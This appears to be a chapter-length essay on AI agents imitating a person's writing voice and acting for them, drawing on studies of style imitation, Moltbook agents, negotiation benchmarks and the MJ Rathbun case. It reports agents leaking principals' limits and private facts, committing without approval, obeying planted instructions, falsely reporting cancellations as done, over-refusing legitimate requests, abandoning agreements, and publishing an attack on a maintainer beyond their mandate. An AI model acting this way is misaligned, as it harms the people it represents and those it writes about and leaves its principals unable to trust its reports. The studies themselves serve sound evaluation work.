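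Models are easier to tell apart by style. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) examines product reviews by 100 people and by six models trying to imitate them. A simple classifier identified whether a human or a particular model had written a review about 87 per cent of the time, and it recognised more than 95 per cent of the human reviews. The most useful clues were ordinary words, especially contractions. Several contractions appear twice in the list of clues, probably because the software counted straight and curly apostrophes separately, so some of the accuracy may come from typography. Even so, the "generic voice" seems to be a group of related styles, none of which belongs to the person the model is writing for.

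Simple changes to the prompt can make a model's output more varied. Zhang and colleagues asked models for five answers with a probability for each, instead of one answer, and got 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in creative writing. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, which more than tripled one measure of variety, although the number of distinct ideas hardly changed. Neither method makes a text more like Owen's writing. Five different refusals give his agent more to choose from, which would help a system that reranks drafts, but the agent still needs a way to identify which of them he might have written.

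### What the agent can learn from

Developers have five main ways to replace the default with one person's voice.

| Method | What the system takes in | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Description | A few words about how the person writes | The model's instructions |
| Samples | A handful of the person's texts | The model's instructions |
| Retrieval | An archive of messages, from which software picks a few each time | The instructions, differently for each message |
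| Learning from edits | The agent's drafts and the person's corrected versions | Usually a stored list of preferences |
| Training | As much of the person's writing as possible | The model itself |

A description is the easiest to supply. Owen could write one himself ("short, direct, no exclamation marks") or have a model write one from a few of his emails. *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026) tested the second approach with 176 people. Each participant wrote a business email alone, a project proposal with sentence-by-sentence suggestions from GPT-4o, and a cover letter with suggestions from the same model, presented as a writing coach called Emma. Half the participants had supplied a sample of their writing. GPT-4o reduced each sample to five characteristics, such as tone, formality and sentence structure, and the software added these to the instructions for every suggestion.

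Participants rated how much each text felt like their own on a seven-point scale. Ratings were 1.03 points lower for the proposal and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter than for the email. The style descriptions raised ratings by 0.43 points and increased the share of the final text that came from the AI by about five percentage points, from nearly 30 per cent.

The drop in ownership is hard to interpret because the texts written with AI help were also different kinds of text from those written without it. Cover letters contain similar claims whoever writes them, so they may feel less personal even without AI help. The gain from personalisation is more trustworthy because the researchers randomly assigned people to the two groups.

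But feeling that a text is yours doesn't make it sound like you. Without a style description, Emma suggested phrases such as "leverage my technical expertise and innovative mindset". With a description based on someone's graduate school application essay, it suggested "I thrive in dynamic environments where innovation meets impact". Zhang, Bu and Dhillon present the second phrase as a match for the writer's formal, aspirational prose. It may be one, but an employer would struggle to tell which phrase the software had personalised.

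Five characteristics can't identify a person, because many people write short, informal sentences, and most of what would distinguish Owen from them has no everyday name. The experiment also points to a risk. People weren't looking very closely at what a text said to begin with, and if they accept more of it when it seems to fit their voice, they may look even less closely.

### Five samples of someone's writing

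A person can give a model samples of their writing instead of describing their style, because the model can pick up their habits from the samples. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested this with texts by 400 everyday authors, drawn from emails at the energy company Enron, news articles, Reddit posts and personal blogs. The researchers gave a model five texts by one author and a summary of a sixth, and told it to write the sixth in the same style. They then used separate software, which they had trained to recognise authorship, to check whether the same person had written the model's version and the real one.

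| Kind of text | Judged same author, with five samples | Judged same author, with no samples |
|---|---|---|
| News | 95–97% | 93–94% |
| Email | 96–97% | 85–86% |
| Reddit | 50–66% | 49–57% |
| Blogs | 17–21% | 8–10% |

The ranges cover six models given writing samples and four given none. Models did well on news and email, but the news result doesn't show that they learned the journalist's style, because a model that had seen none of the journalist's writing still passed more than nine times in ten. The two texts had the same content, which probably helped, and a news article leaves little room for a personal style.

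A second test is more informative about email. Wang and colleagues had other software pick, from everyone in the collection, the five people most likely to have written each text. Without samples, the right person was among the five for 27 to 29 per cent of the AI-written emails. With samples, this rose to between 56 and 62 per cent, compared with about 80 per cent for real emails. So the samples helped the AI write more like the person, but a good deal was still missing. Results were nearly the same with two samples as with ten.

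Blogs, where people write most freely, gave the worst results. This is discouraging for anyone who wants an agent to sound like them in messages to friends.

Wang and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025. Gupta and Ishihara used newer models and a stricter test, in which the new text was about a different subject from the samples. They gave each model three Amazon reviews by the same person, about 2,100 words in all, and asked for a review in another product category. They tried a brief prompt and one that gave more guidance on style and told the model not to copy sentences or phrases.

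Gupta and Ishihara measured how close each imitation was to the person's own reviews, using cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) and LUAR, the same family of style embeddings that Baumler and colleagues chose. To set a threshold for success, they first compared pairs of genuine reviews from 2,144 people. Two reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.371 apart. A cut-off of 0.2648 best separated the two groups, so an imitation succeeded if its distance from the person's own reviews was below that.

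Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.5 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast. GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded. On average, every model except Gemini wrote reviews that were no closer to the target author than a random stranger's would be.

The researchers had made the task easier than it would be for most people by choosing the 100 authors whose own reviews were most alike, with an average distance of 0.131 between each person's six chosen reviews. Five of the six models imitated more consistent authors more closely. How distinctive an author was compared with other people made no reliable difference.

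### The best imitator copied

Gemini led because it copied sentences from the samples. Gupta and Ishihara counted the sentences in the AI-written reviews that exactly matched one in the samples. Gemini's reviews contained 743 with the brief prompt and 690, or about three and a half per review, with the prompt that prohibited copying. When the researchers checked three of each person's own reviews against the other three, they found 58 exact matches across all 100 people.

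Gemini also copied sentences and swapped a few words. For example, one reviewer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini replaced "fitbit" with "the developers". An authorship test based on embeddings will score such a review as close to the original because parts of it are copied. Without Gemini's results, the highest success rate was Claude's 2.5 per cent.

When an agent writes real messages, copying causes a worse problem than a false score, because a copied sentence keeps its original meaning. One sentence Gemini copied, "happy with this purchase I would buy this again", became a recommendation of something the reviewer had never bought. If Ruth once told a small magazine, "No rush on the invoice, pay me whenever suits," an agent that reuses the line because it sounds like her would let the publisher put off paying her indefinitely.

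Most of the other models had the opposite problem and reused too little. People repeat themselves from one review to the next, with favourite phrases and stock ways of starting a complaint. GPT 5.2 shared only two or three exact sentences with the samples under either prompt, far fewer than people share with their own earlier writing. Telling a model not to copy may even make its imitation less accurate, because some repetition is part of a person's style. An agent would have to distinguish a phrase Ruth uses all the time from a statement she made once.

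These results don't contradict the high scores for email in Wang and colleagues' study, because the software there compared two versions of the same message, whereas Gupta and Ishihara compared reviews of different products. An agent normally faces the second situation, since the email it has to write doesn't exist yet. Gupta and Ishihara acknowledge that human readers may be less strict than their embedding-based test, so an imitation that fails it could still deceive an inattentive reader. Helen knows Owen's emails well, so she is probably harder to fool than most readers.

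### Past messages and corrections

Retrieval should improve on a fixed set of samples by finding the most relevant ones each time. When Owen's agent has to refuse a deadline, it could search his sent mail for earlier emails about deadlines and put those in the prompt.

Wang and colleagues tried something similar, choosing five samples on the same topic as the text the model had to write instead of five at random. This made the imitations worse. The share of emails that the software attributed to the right person within five guesses fell from 69 to 36 per cent, and on Reddit the share fell from 35 to 17 per cent. Wang and colleagues think that texts on one topic show too little of an author's range. A more direct measure of stylistic features hardly changed, so the imitations may not have worsened as much as the attribution results imply. Even so, a search engine that matches topics is a poor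 way to choose samples of someone's voice.

Choosing examples that match the recipient and the purpose may work better. For the refusal to Helen, Owen's emails to her on any subject and his refusals to other colleagues seem more useful than everything he has written about deadlines. This is a guess that Wang and colleagues' experiment doesn't test.

Retrieval will also work less well as the agent writes more of Owen's email. After a year, many of the emails in his sent folder will be ones the agent drafted and he approved. If the software treats these as samples of his writing, the agent will imitate its own default style instead of his. The system should record which messages Owen wrote himself and learn only from those.

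Corrections are a more precise source, because they show what the agent wrote and what the person wanted instead. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to use them. A language model compares its draft with the user's edited version and writes down a preference that would explain the changes. When a similar task comes up, it retrieves those preferences and follows them. The tests used summaries and emails, with GPT-4 playing the user.

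Real users would give such a system much less to learn from. Most of the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study left the AI's paragraph as it was, and a system that learns from edits can easily mistake a lack of edits for approval. If Owen never removes "I hope this finds you well", his agent will infer that he likes it. If he changes "some concerns" to "can't support", the agent has to infer whether he prefers blunt language in general or was correcting a mistake about this one decision. Inferring a general preference would make his next email to a nervous new tester unnecessarily harsh.

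Trial-Error-Explain, a later method by Cho and colleagues (2025), uses texts the person has already written instead of waiting for corrections. The model tries to reproduce these texts and adds its failed attempts to the prompt, with explanations of what was wrong. Wang and colleagues consider such repeated querying too slow and expensive for everyday use. That objection weakens as models get cheaper, especially since an agent could practice once, overnight, and keep the results.

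### Training on everything an author wrote

All these methods leave the model unchanged. Fine-tuning the model on one person's writing has produced the most impressive imitations. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked graduates of leading American creative writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini wrote passages too, working from instructions and examples. 28 expert readers with similar degrees and 516 other college-educated readers compared the human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

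The experts thought the human writers were better imitators. The odds ratio for style was 0.16, so the AI passage won about 29 per cent of comparisons. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT separately on the complete works of each of 30 authors. The experts' odds ratio for style rose to 8.16, and the AI passage won 74 per cent of comparisons. For writing quality, the odds ratio rose from 0.13 to 1.87, and the AI passage won 58 per cent. The other readers had no clear preference on style before the fine-tuning, but afterwards they chose the AI passage 80 per cent of the time.

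Fine-tuning also removed many of the usual signs of AI writing, such as a high density of clichés. A detector called Pangram flagged 97 per cent of the passages from prompted models and 3 per cent of those from the fine-tuned ones. The median cost was $81 per author.

So a model can learn a particular voice well enough to convince professional writers. But it only beat other people's imitations. The readers never compared the AI's version of Atwood with a passage by Atwood herself, whereas everyone who knows Owen will compare his agent's emails with the ones he writes himself.

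In the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), Dhillon says that the fine-tuned model still struggled with one author, Tony Tulathimutte. He attributes this to Tulathimutte having written fewer books than most of the others, and to his work's dependence on transgressive humour, internet slang and sudden changes of tone. The first reason is doubtful, because the study found almost no relationship across the 30 authors between the amount of training text and the quality of the imitation. The second suggests that a model imitates a steady voice better than one that keeps changing, and Gupta and Ishihara found the same with consistent reviewers.

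### Why Owen is harder to imitate than a novelist

Most people's writing varies more than a novelist's. A novel goes through many drafts and an editor, and its author may spend years keeping the voice consistent. In a single morning, Owen might send a joke to a tester, a careful apology to a hotel and three words to Helen. All three messages are in his voice, but an average of them would suit none of the recipients.

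A model's training data probably also included a famous author's work. Atwood's books, reviews of them, interviews and parodies are all over the internet, so fine-tuning may refine what the model has already learned about her writing. It has no such background on Owen. But this advantage has limits, because the prompted models had it too and the experts still disliked their imitations.

The amount of text needed is not a large obstacle for someone who writes a lot of email. Chakrabarty and colleagues' cheapest model cost $25, including $3 to generate text. At their price of $25 per million tokens, the remaining $22 pays for training on about 900,000 tokens, or very roughly 650,000 words, including any repetition during training. If Owen writes forty fifty-word emails a day, he produces that much in about a year and a half. But many of them will be short replies like "Thanks, Tuesday works",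 and others will include salaries, complaints about colleagues and job references. A model trained on his emails could repeat this private information to the wrong person. Wang and colleagues add that most people supply only a few samples and that a separate model for every user would be expensive to maintain.

### Caricature, and the wrong occasion

A person's voice depends on how often they do things as well as what they do, so an agent can imitate someone's habits well and still sound wrong if it overuses them. Ruth, for example, often ends an email with a joke, but not always. An agent that is told only that she "ends with a joke", or that sees three samples that all happen to end with one, could joke every time and sound like a caricature of her.

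Zhang and colleagues' formula suggests how training could make this worse, although they didn't apply it to personal habits. Suppose a base model that has read Ruth's emails would correctly add a joke to 60 per cent of them. If γ is 3 and the versions with and without a joke are equally good, training raises the share to 0.216 / (0.216 + 0.064), or 77 per cent. Training strengthens whatever is already likely, so the same process that removes jokes from a generic email could add too many to Ruth's. Gupta and Ishihara's results suggest that too little imitation is more common now, but caricature may become more of a problem as models get better at noticing habits.

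The occasion matters as much as the frequency. If the art director's father dies, Ruth will write something short and serious, with no joke. None of the refusals, invoices and friendly chat in her sent folder shows how she writes to someone who is grieving. A human assistant would know to leave out the joke, and a current model very likely would too, but the model might use the same default condolences that everybody else is sending.

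Wang and colleagues, like Gupta and Ishihara, tested imitation only within one kind of writing, using emails to imitate emails and reviews to imitate reviews. Wang and colleagues couldn't find collections in which the same people wrote in several genres. So there is little evidence about how well an agent that has learned from Owen's work emails would write his wedding speech. It should probably ask him for a few sentences of his own first. In Wang and colleagues' study, giving the model the opening words of the real text made the result look more human to an AI detector in most cases, but didn't reliably make it look more like the author's writing.

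A person's habits can also obscure what they mean. In the variant where Helen is new to the company, an agent that had learned Owen's habit of writing "some concerns" to mean no would use the phrase with her too, and she would take it literally. For that one sentence, the agent should write less like Owen and tell her that he can't support the June date.

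## What goes wrong when the agent speaks without review?

When the agent sends messages on its own, Owen has no chance to notice beforehand that it has changed "can't support" to "some concerns". The agent also has more to decide, because nobody has told it which facts to mention, when to give way, or whether to write at all.

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, has a large public record of this kind of writing. Owners connect an OpenClaw agent to the site, and the software prompts the agent at regular intervals to read, comment and post. Luo and colleagues compared 10,659 agents with their owners, using the first week of posts and up to ten of each owner's recent tweets.

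They measured 43 features of each owner's and each agent's writing, including topics such as cryptocurrency, moral and political values, emotional tone, and style, such as sentence length and capitalization. For each feature, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if ranking the owners by that feature gives the same order as ranking their agents, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

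The correlation was positive and statistically significant for 37 of the 43 features, but usually small. The median was 0.067, and the highest, for capital letters, was 0.174. Agents whose owners wrote joyfully were no more joyful than the rest. Ten tweets are a small sample of anyone's writing, so the real resemblance may be stronger. Luo and colleagues also cite earlier work in which one person's style on two platforms correlated at only 0.10 to 0.15. Even so, the median correlation accounts for less than half of one per cent of the variation in the agents' ranks.

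The agents also revealed facts about their owners. The researchers used a model, Claude Haiku, to search 44,588 posts for personal information about the owner that wasn't in the agent's public bio. Counting only cases the model was confident about, 14.0 per cent of posts and 34.6 per cent of agents disclosed something. Three-quarters of those posts mentioned the owner's work, which is often harmless. But 4.0 per cent of agents disclosed something about their owner's finances and 1.0 per cent something about their health. One agent wrote that courts had seized its owner's bank accounts.

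Two of the researchers checked 376 of the confident cases and rejected 12 per cent. They didn't check whether the disclosures were true, and they acknowledge that a model may have made some of them up. An agent that invents its owner's bankruptcy misrepresents him more seriously than one that reports a real bankruptcy, even though the invention doesn't breach his privacy.

### Why did the agents that resembled their owners disclose more?

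Luo and colleagues combined the 43 features into one similarity score for each pair. An agent whose score was one standard deviation higher was 1.32 percentage points more likely to disclose something, after allowing for how much it posted and several other differences. That would raise the average agent's risk from 34.6 to about 35.9 per cent. For agents whose owners had ten usable tweets, and whose owners' habits the researchers could therefore measure best, the increase was 3.40 points.

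The likely reason is that an agent learns to resemble its owner from the same material that contains the owner's private information. If Ruth's agent has spent the winter helping her chase late payments, it has picked up her dry way of complaining about publishers and also knows which ones haven't paid. A post about what it has learned from Ruth could easily include both.

Part of the link between disclosing information about an owner and resembling that owner may come from how the two were measured. An agent that writes about its owner's programming job discloses the job, and the same sentences make it look more like an owner who tweets about programming. Most disclosures concerned work, so this overlap could affect the result.

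The design also leaves other explanations open. An owner may have put personal details in a private configuration file and been happy for the agent to use them. Luo and colleagues argue that many disclosures were unintended, because 47.4 per cent of the posts containing them were negative or mocking, but some owners may have enjoyed that tone or asked for it. They also say that the owners' tweets all came before the agents' posts, which would rule out agents influencing their owners. However, they collected each owner's latest tweets on 7 February, after the agents had started posting, so an owner who tweeted that week about the agent's favourite subjects would look more like the agent.

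People may have written some of the posts themselves. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* describes a huge amount of human activity on Moltbook passed off as AI behaviour. Luo and colleagues ran one test without accounts whose daily rhythm looked human, such as those that rarely posted overnight, and another without the fifth of accounts that posted at the most irregular intervals. The main results held in both, but neither test addresses cases where owners told their agents what to post and let the software choose the time.

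### A little like their owners and a lot like one another

Another study of Moltbook seems at first to contradict the idea that agents carry their owners' personalities into public. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days and found that 91.4 per cent of the agents that posted never returned to their own threads. Nearly two-thirds of comments had no argumentative connection to the post they answered, and 97.9 per cent of agents never posted in a community that matched their own bio.

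The researchers trace much of this to Moltbook's instruction files. Every 30 minutes, an agent fetches a checklist from the site and carries it out. Agents changed their behaviour immediately when the site introduced a firm limit on posting, but they ignored its encouragement to upvote good posts until upvoting became a step in the checklist.

Both sets of findings can be true, because a correlation measures how agents differ, not how much they have in common. A thousand agents could all write cheerful posts that nobody answers, while those owned by cryptocurrency traders mention Bitcoin slightly more often. Luo and colleagues' data fit this pattern. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average emotional tone was 0.447 for agents and 0.129 for their owners. Their conclusion that agents like these don't produce homogeneous content is therefore too strong.

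Many of these posts are also hard to call faithful or unfaithful to the owner's intent, because the owner may not have had one. The agent posted because posting was on its checklist. It then needed something to write about, and details from the owner's life are convenient material.

### One polite reply

A counterparty has a reason to draw such details out. Suppose that Ruth now leaves the haggling with the art director to her agent, and gives it a fuller brief:

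> hold at $1,200. I'd go to $1,100 rather than lose them but ask me before you agree to anything under 1,200. don't tell them October's empty

The art director writes that he understands her position, and asks whether there is really no room at all. The agent answers in her name:

> There's always a little room on price, and I'd much rather agree on a number than miss out on the next book. October is quiet for me, so I could go as low as $1,100. Let's settle on that, and I'll send you a new invoice today.

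This reply is friendly, as Ruth wanted, and nothing in it is false. But the agent has revealed that she is short of work and what her lowest price is. It has lowered the price by $100 in answer to a mild question from someone who hadn't named a figure. It has also committed her to a price she had told it to ask her about. Someone who checked only the price would miss these problems, because $1,100 is within her limit.

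*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) reports a test in which a real model did something similar. It was acting for a customer in a dispute with an internet provider, which had offered a $140 credit. The model asked for $165 and warned that the customer would file a formal complaint if they couldn't agree "at or above $145". That was the lowest amount she was privately willing to accept, and the provider settled at exactly $145. The threat sounded firm, but it revealed her limit and lost her the chance of a larger credit.

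### Bargaining within a mandate

Liu's test contains 252 situations, such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales, each played against seven versions of the counterparty, for a total of 1,764 scenarios. The agent receives a brief much like Ruth's, with a figure it may accept without asking, a worse one it must never go beyond, and an instruction to ask about anything in between. It may also hold private facts and documents it needs permission to share.

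In 30 per cent of the scenarios, the principal tightens the limit after the conversation has started. In 10 per cent, no acceptable deal exists, so the agent should walk away. Liu counts an episode as a faithful success only if the agent reaches the right outcome without breaking the limit, skipping a required approval or revealing confidential information.

The counterparty is a program with fixed rules, which makes it possible to put a price on a disclosure. Liu measures the value of a deal as

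surplus = (v − r) / (v* − r)

where v is the agreed amount, r is the principal's limit and v* is the best amount a faithful agent could have obtained. If the art director would have paid the full $1,200, a deal at $1,150 would give Ruth a surplus of 0.5 and a deal at $1,100 would give her nothing.

A simple rule-based agent that Liu wrote for comparison achieved faithful success in 92 per cent of scenarios, with an average surplus of 0.70. Adding one sentence that stated the principal's limit reduced the surplus to zero, because the counterparty program is written to offer exactly the limit once it is disclosed. Liu acknowledges that current language models often fail to exploit such information, so a real counterparty might take less advantage of it.

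Liu then tested 17 language models on 1,435 of the scenarios. The most faithful model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, succeeded in 75 per cent of them and the least faithful in 6 per cent.

| What the agent did | Range across the 17 models | Most faithful model |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed to terms beyond the principal's limit | 1–26% | 1% |
| Agreed to terms or shared a document without the required approval | 2–23% | 10% |
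| Told the counterparty the principal's limit | 2–80% | 2% |
| Revealed a sensitive fact or document | 3–33% | 7% |
| Obeyed an instruction planted in the counterparty's message, where there was one | 5–57% | 25% |

Nearly all the models were better at staying within the limit than at keeping it secret. They reached 13,755 agreements, and 48 per cent of these involved at least one breach. For Gemma-4-26B-A4B the figure was 18 per cent. A principal who judged the agent by whether it got a deal would have missed all these breaches.

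Changing the mandate also caused errors. After the principal tightened the limit, 13 per cent of the agreements that agents reached met only the old limit. If Ruth wrote halfway through, "actually, nothing under $1,150," an agent making this mistake would still accept $1,100.

Most of the models' failures occurred without any pressure or tricks. Against a cooperative counterparty that used no tricks, the models averaged only 38 per cent faithful success. False deadlines and invented company policies barely changed that rate, but planted instructions, such as a fake compliance check that required a passport number, lowered it to 25 per cent. Ruth's agent likewise failed when the art director asked it a friendly question.

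The models tested were open-weight, with at most 120 billion parameters, and Liu turned their extended reasoning off or kept it low. Frontier commercial models would probably do better, but we can't tell from this test by how much.

### Keeping quiet can fail the principal too

An agent could protect Ruth's secrets by replying to the art director, "I am unable to discuss pricing," but that would make her sound like a call centre and might lose her the client.

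*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) includes this kind of failure in a test of 13 models. In each case, the agent receives a briefing with private facts and limits, and another language model plays a counterparty who probes, flatters or pressures it. The agent can fail by revealing a fact, giving in, hinting that its principal is desperate, putting confidential information into a document or exposing a third party's secrets. In other cases, the principal makes a harmless request, such as asking for a summary of her own notes, and the agent fails if it refuses.

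Nine models failed in fewer than 20 per cent of runs. GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B failed in 54 to 75 per cent, and GLM-4.6 was in between. The three worst models failed mainly by refusing legitimate requests, even without any instruction to be careful, and rarely leaked anything. The gap held on 24 new cases, where the better group failed at most 24 per cent of the time and the worse group at least 76 per cent.

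Li and Shi wrote a prompt with seven rules to make agents more loyal. Under these rules, the agent must treat the counterparty as a stranger whose urgency is a bargaining tactic, and refuse without naming what it is withholding. Saying "I can't share their medical history", for instance, reveals that there is one worth hiding. The prompt didn't help the models that refused too much. It also made an otherwise selective model mistake its own principal for the stranger in 9 of 12 runs. Labelling each message with its sender reduced this to 3.

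Liu tried the same rules on one model, Qwen3.5-9B. Breaches became rarer, but the share of episodes that ended in a deal fell from 59 to 26 per cent, and faithful success fell by 7 percentage points. A separate program for blocking unauthorised agreements stopped nearly all of them but did not prevent disclosure, because it didn't check the messages.

Li and Shi argue that the trade-off between leaking and refusing is structural, because none of their prompts or training methods escaped it. That is some evidence, but it doesn't rule out better methods that could. Their scoring also has a weakness, since the main judge, GPT-5 mini, was one of the models under test. Three judges agreed perfectly on 60 transcripts, but the researchers had chosen those transcripts because the right verdict was clear.

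### A good description gives away the price

Ruth's agent could have revealed roughly what she would accept even without disclosing her limit or her empty October. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) studied how this happens when an agent buys wireless headphones.

Researchers wrote six profiles of buyers that suggested maximum prices from $50 to $500 without stating a budget. One described a consultant who takes long flights, makes client calls and wants "a reliable premium product". A buyer agent was given a profile of the person it represented and exchanged up to four rounds of messages with a seller's agent. Another model then read the conversation, without seeing the profile or the product catalogue, and estimated the most that the buyer would pay.

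When the intended price rose by $100, the estimated price also rose by $100 on average, although individual estimates were off by an average of $48. The researchers then deleted every mention of the buyer's job, lifestyle, possessions and finances from the conversations, and the estimate still rose by $93 for every $100. The agent had revealed the price through the questions it asked and the differences it treated as important, since a shopper who deliberates over $40 probably isn't going to spend $500.

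In a comparison condition, the agent received a budget figure, with strict orders to keep it secret, and no description of the buyer. The estimate rose by only $21 for each extra $100 in the budget. These agents had no character to act out, so they shopped in much the same way whatever their budget. Liu's agents also had secret figures but often revealed them, perhaps because haggling over a sum gives an agent more chances to state its limit than choosing headphones does.

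The buyers weren't real people, which limits the result. The researchers assigned each profile its price, and a language model then recovered that price from another model's behaviour. This may show that models share stereotypes about consultants and students. Such an agent could misrepresent a real consultant who hates spending money on gadgets, and the seller would overestimate what she would pay.

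Telling the agent to keep secrets won't stop the leak for people who do fit their profiles, though, because the agent isn't stating anything it could leave out. Alavi and Nozari suggest changing the arrangement instead, for example by putting an anonymising intermediary between buyer and seller or rotating profiles. Both make the agent less like the person it shops for. As on Moltbook, the information that lets the agent act like its principal also lets other people learn about her.

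### Agreements that the agent forgets

If the art director also has an agent, the two agents may talk without either person seeing the conversation. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) tested how well two agents could reach an understanding and act on it.

In the game, two agents buy materials from a shared supply. Each has private projects that need certain combinations, such as three units of wood and two of stone. They exchange up to five messages each and then place their orders separately. If their combined orders exceed the supply of any material, neither scores. The game used only problems that each model could solve alone when it had all the information, so failures had to come from the interaction. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 games of four rounds each.

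When the agents' goals conflicted most, conversation raised their joint score from 18.0 to 63.2 per cent of the best possible. But they still ordered too much in 15.7 per cent of all rounds. According to a model's judgments of the transcripts, an agent had abandoned an agreement in 41.7 per cent of those failed rounds.

The agents' private notes give some idea of why. In some games, one agent proposed a division, the other accepted it, and the proposer then worked out its order from scratch without mentioning the proposal. In others, the agent noticed an option that paid it more and took it. The first pattern looks like forgetting and the second more like cheating, but Yao and colleagues say that separating the two needs further work. Human annotators agreed only moderately with the model that judged the transcripts, so the percentages are rough.

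Giving the agents more information reduced misunderstandings much more than it reduced abandoned agreements. With one pair of models, the researchers showed both agents all the projects before the conversation began. Misunderstandings about what the other agent wanted fell from 37.5 to 1.0 per cent of rounds, while abandoned agreements fell only from 14.8 to 13.8 per cent.

Suppose Owen's agent tells a hotel's agent that the hotel can have the test server on Monday, then reserves the server for Owen's team all week. Even if the message was exactly what Owen wanted to convey, the hotel will conclude that he broke his word, because the agent also represents him through its actions.

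The agents also tended to divide things equally. They ordered identical amounts of a shared material in 12.5 per cent of rounds, and nearly half of those rounds produced a worse result than the agents could have had. An equal split sounds reasonable, so a polite agent can easily make this mistake. The midpoint between Ruth's $1,200 and the $960 that the art director first wanted is $1,080, which is below her limit.

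### What the agent tells its owner afterwards

Ruth can still limit the damage if she finds out quickly what her agent has done. But if she doesn't read its messages, she depends on its report. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested such reports as part of a study of 17 open-weight models that book services and cancel subscriptions for a user.

Some of the simulated companies made cancelling difficult, with discounts, offers to pause the subscription and a survey at the end. The agent failed to cancel in 440 of these attempts, and in 184 of them it told the user that it had succeeded. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, made 108 of the false reports, while nine of the 17 models always managed to cancel. A user who believes a false report has no reason to check and will keep paying.

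The wording of the mandate made a big difference. All the users had asked to cancel. When they had also said in advance that they didn't want any offers, no agent accepted one in 1,343 attempts. Without that sentence, agents accepted a discount or a pause 168 times, and three models accounted for almost all of these cases. Most people would take a request to cancel as ruling out a pause, but those models apparently did not.

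In the booking tasks, users had named two personal details that the agent should ask about before sharing. Agents shared one without asking in 22 per cent of ordinary episodes. In nearly all of these, the agent's only mistake was not letting the user decide, because the detail was accurate and the company needed it for the booking.

Asking more questions wouldn't necessarily help. The most successful models tended to ask fewer unnecessary questions, and some of the models that interrupted the user most still failed to ask the questions that mattered.

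### The post about Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts (Willison, 2026). An account named crabby-rathbun had proposed a small performance improvement on GitHub, where the library's developers work, and Shambaugh had closed the proposal. The account replied with a link to the post.

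According to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*, Shambaugh closed the proposal because the task was open only to human contributors. The post, quoted by 404 Media, complained that he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors" and accused him of gatekeeping. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports that the agent had gone through his earlier contributions and built a story of hypocrisy and selfishness around them. The complaint was partly true, since the task did exclude AI agents, but the post treated that restriction as a flaw in Shambaugh's character.

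The exchange on GitHub and the post were public, but most of what is known about the owner comes from the owner, who came forward anonymously in mid-February. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the owner called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software by itself. The agent ran on OpenClaw, on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the owner switched between several AI models. The owner apologised to Shambaugh and said they had neither commissioned the post nor read it before it appeared.

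If that account is true, the agent went far beyond its mandate to contribute code. There is little reason to doubt that the operator set up the agent and left it unsupervised, since that is embarrassing to admit. The operator's denial is harder to believe because it is more convenient for them.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog), Shambaugh says the agent, MJ Rathbun, wrote and published the post autonomously. This is a reasonable inference from how it behaved, but a reader commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) objected that nobody can know this without seeing the prompt. 404 Media likewise called MJ Rathbun an "alleged" AI agent.

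The operator may also have influenced the post without asking for it. Jonas' Corner, a personal blog, says that the operator revealed the agent's personality file, which did not order the agent to do harm but gave it aggressive, high-status traits. Such a file could well make an agent more likely to attack someone who rejects its work. The claim that it did so here is also an inference, and the switching between models makes it harder to test, because the same file might produce an attack with one model and a polite reply with another.

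Even the reporting on the case needs care. Ars Technica withdrew its article about the post because it contained quotations that AI had fabricated.

The public evidence is also consistent with a less surprising explanation, that a person wrote or requested the attack and then blamed the agent. In that case, the post would have represented the agent's owner faithfully. MJ Rathbun had its own name and accounts, so readers had no particular person to attribute the post to. But Ruth's agent writes from her address, so if it sent the art director an attack like this, he would assume it came from her, and she would have to persuade him that she had neither written nor requested it.

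## Should the agent follow the principal's words, intentions or interests?

If Ruth had asked for the attack herself, she couldn't blame the agent for writing it, but she might still wish that it hadn't. Suppose the publisher is two months late in paying for the cover. At 11.40 one night she types to her agent:

> tell him he's a liar and a cheapskate and I'll never draw for them again. send it now

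A woman tells her agent one night to send an insulting message to a publisher she works with. The agent still has an earlier note in which she said she wanted to keep working with the publisher. If the agent follows her words, it will send the message, which is probably also what she intends that night. But the message may be against her interests, because the publisher provides a third of her income.

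Usually an agent doesn't have to choose, because what Ruth types is also what she means and is reasonably good for her.

### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have long argued over the same choice for elected representatives, who can act as delegates and vote as the voters instruct, or act as trustees and use their own judgement about what is good for the voters. Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that he would use his own judgement.

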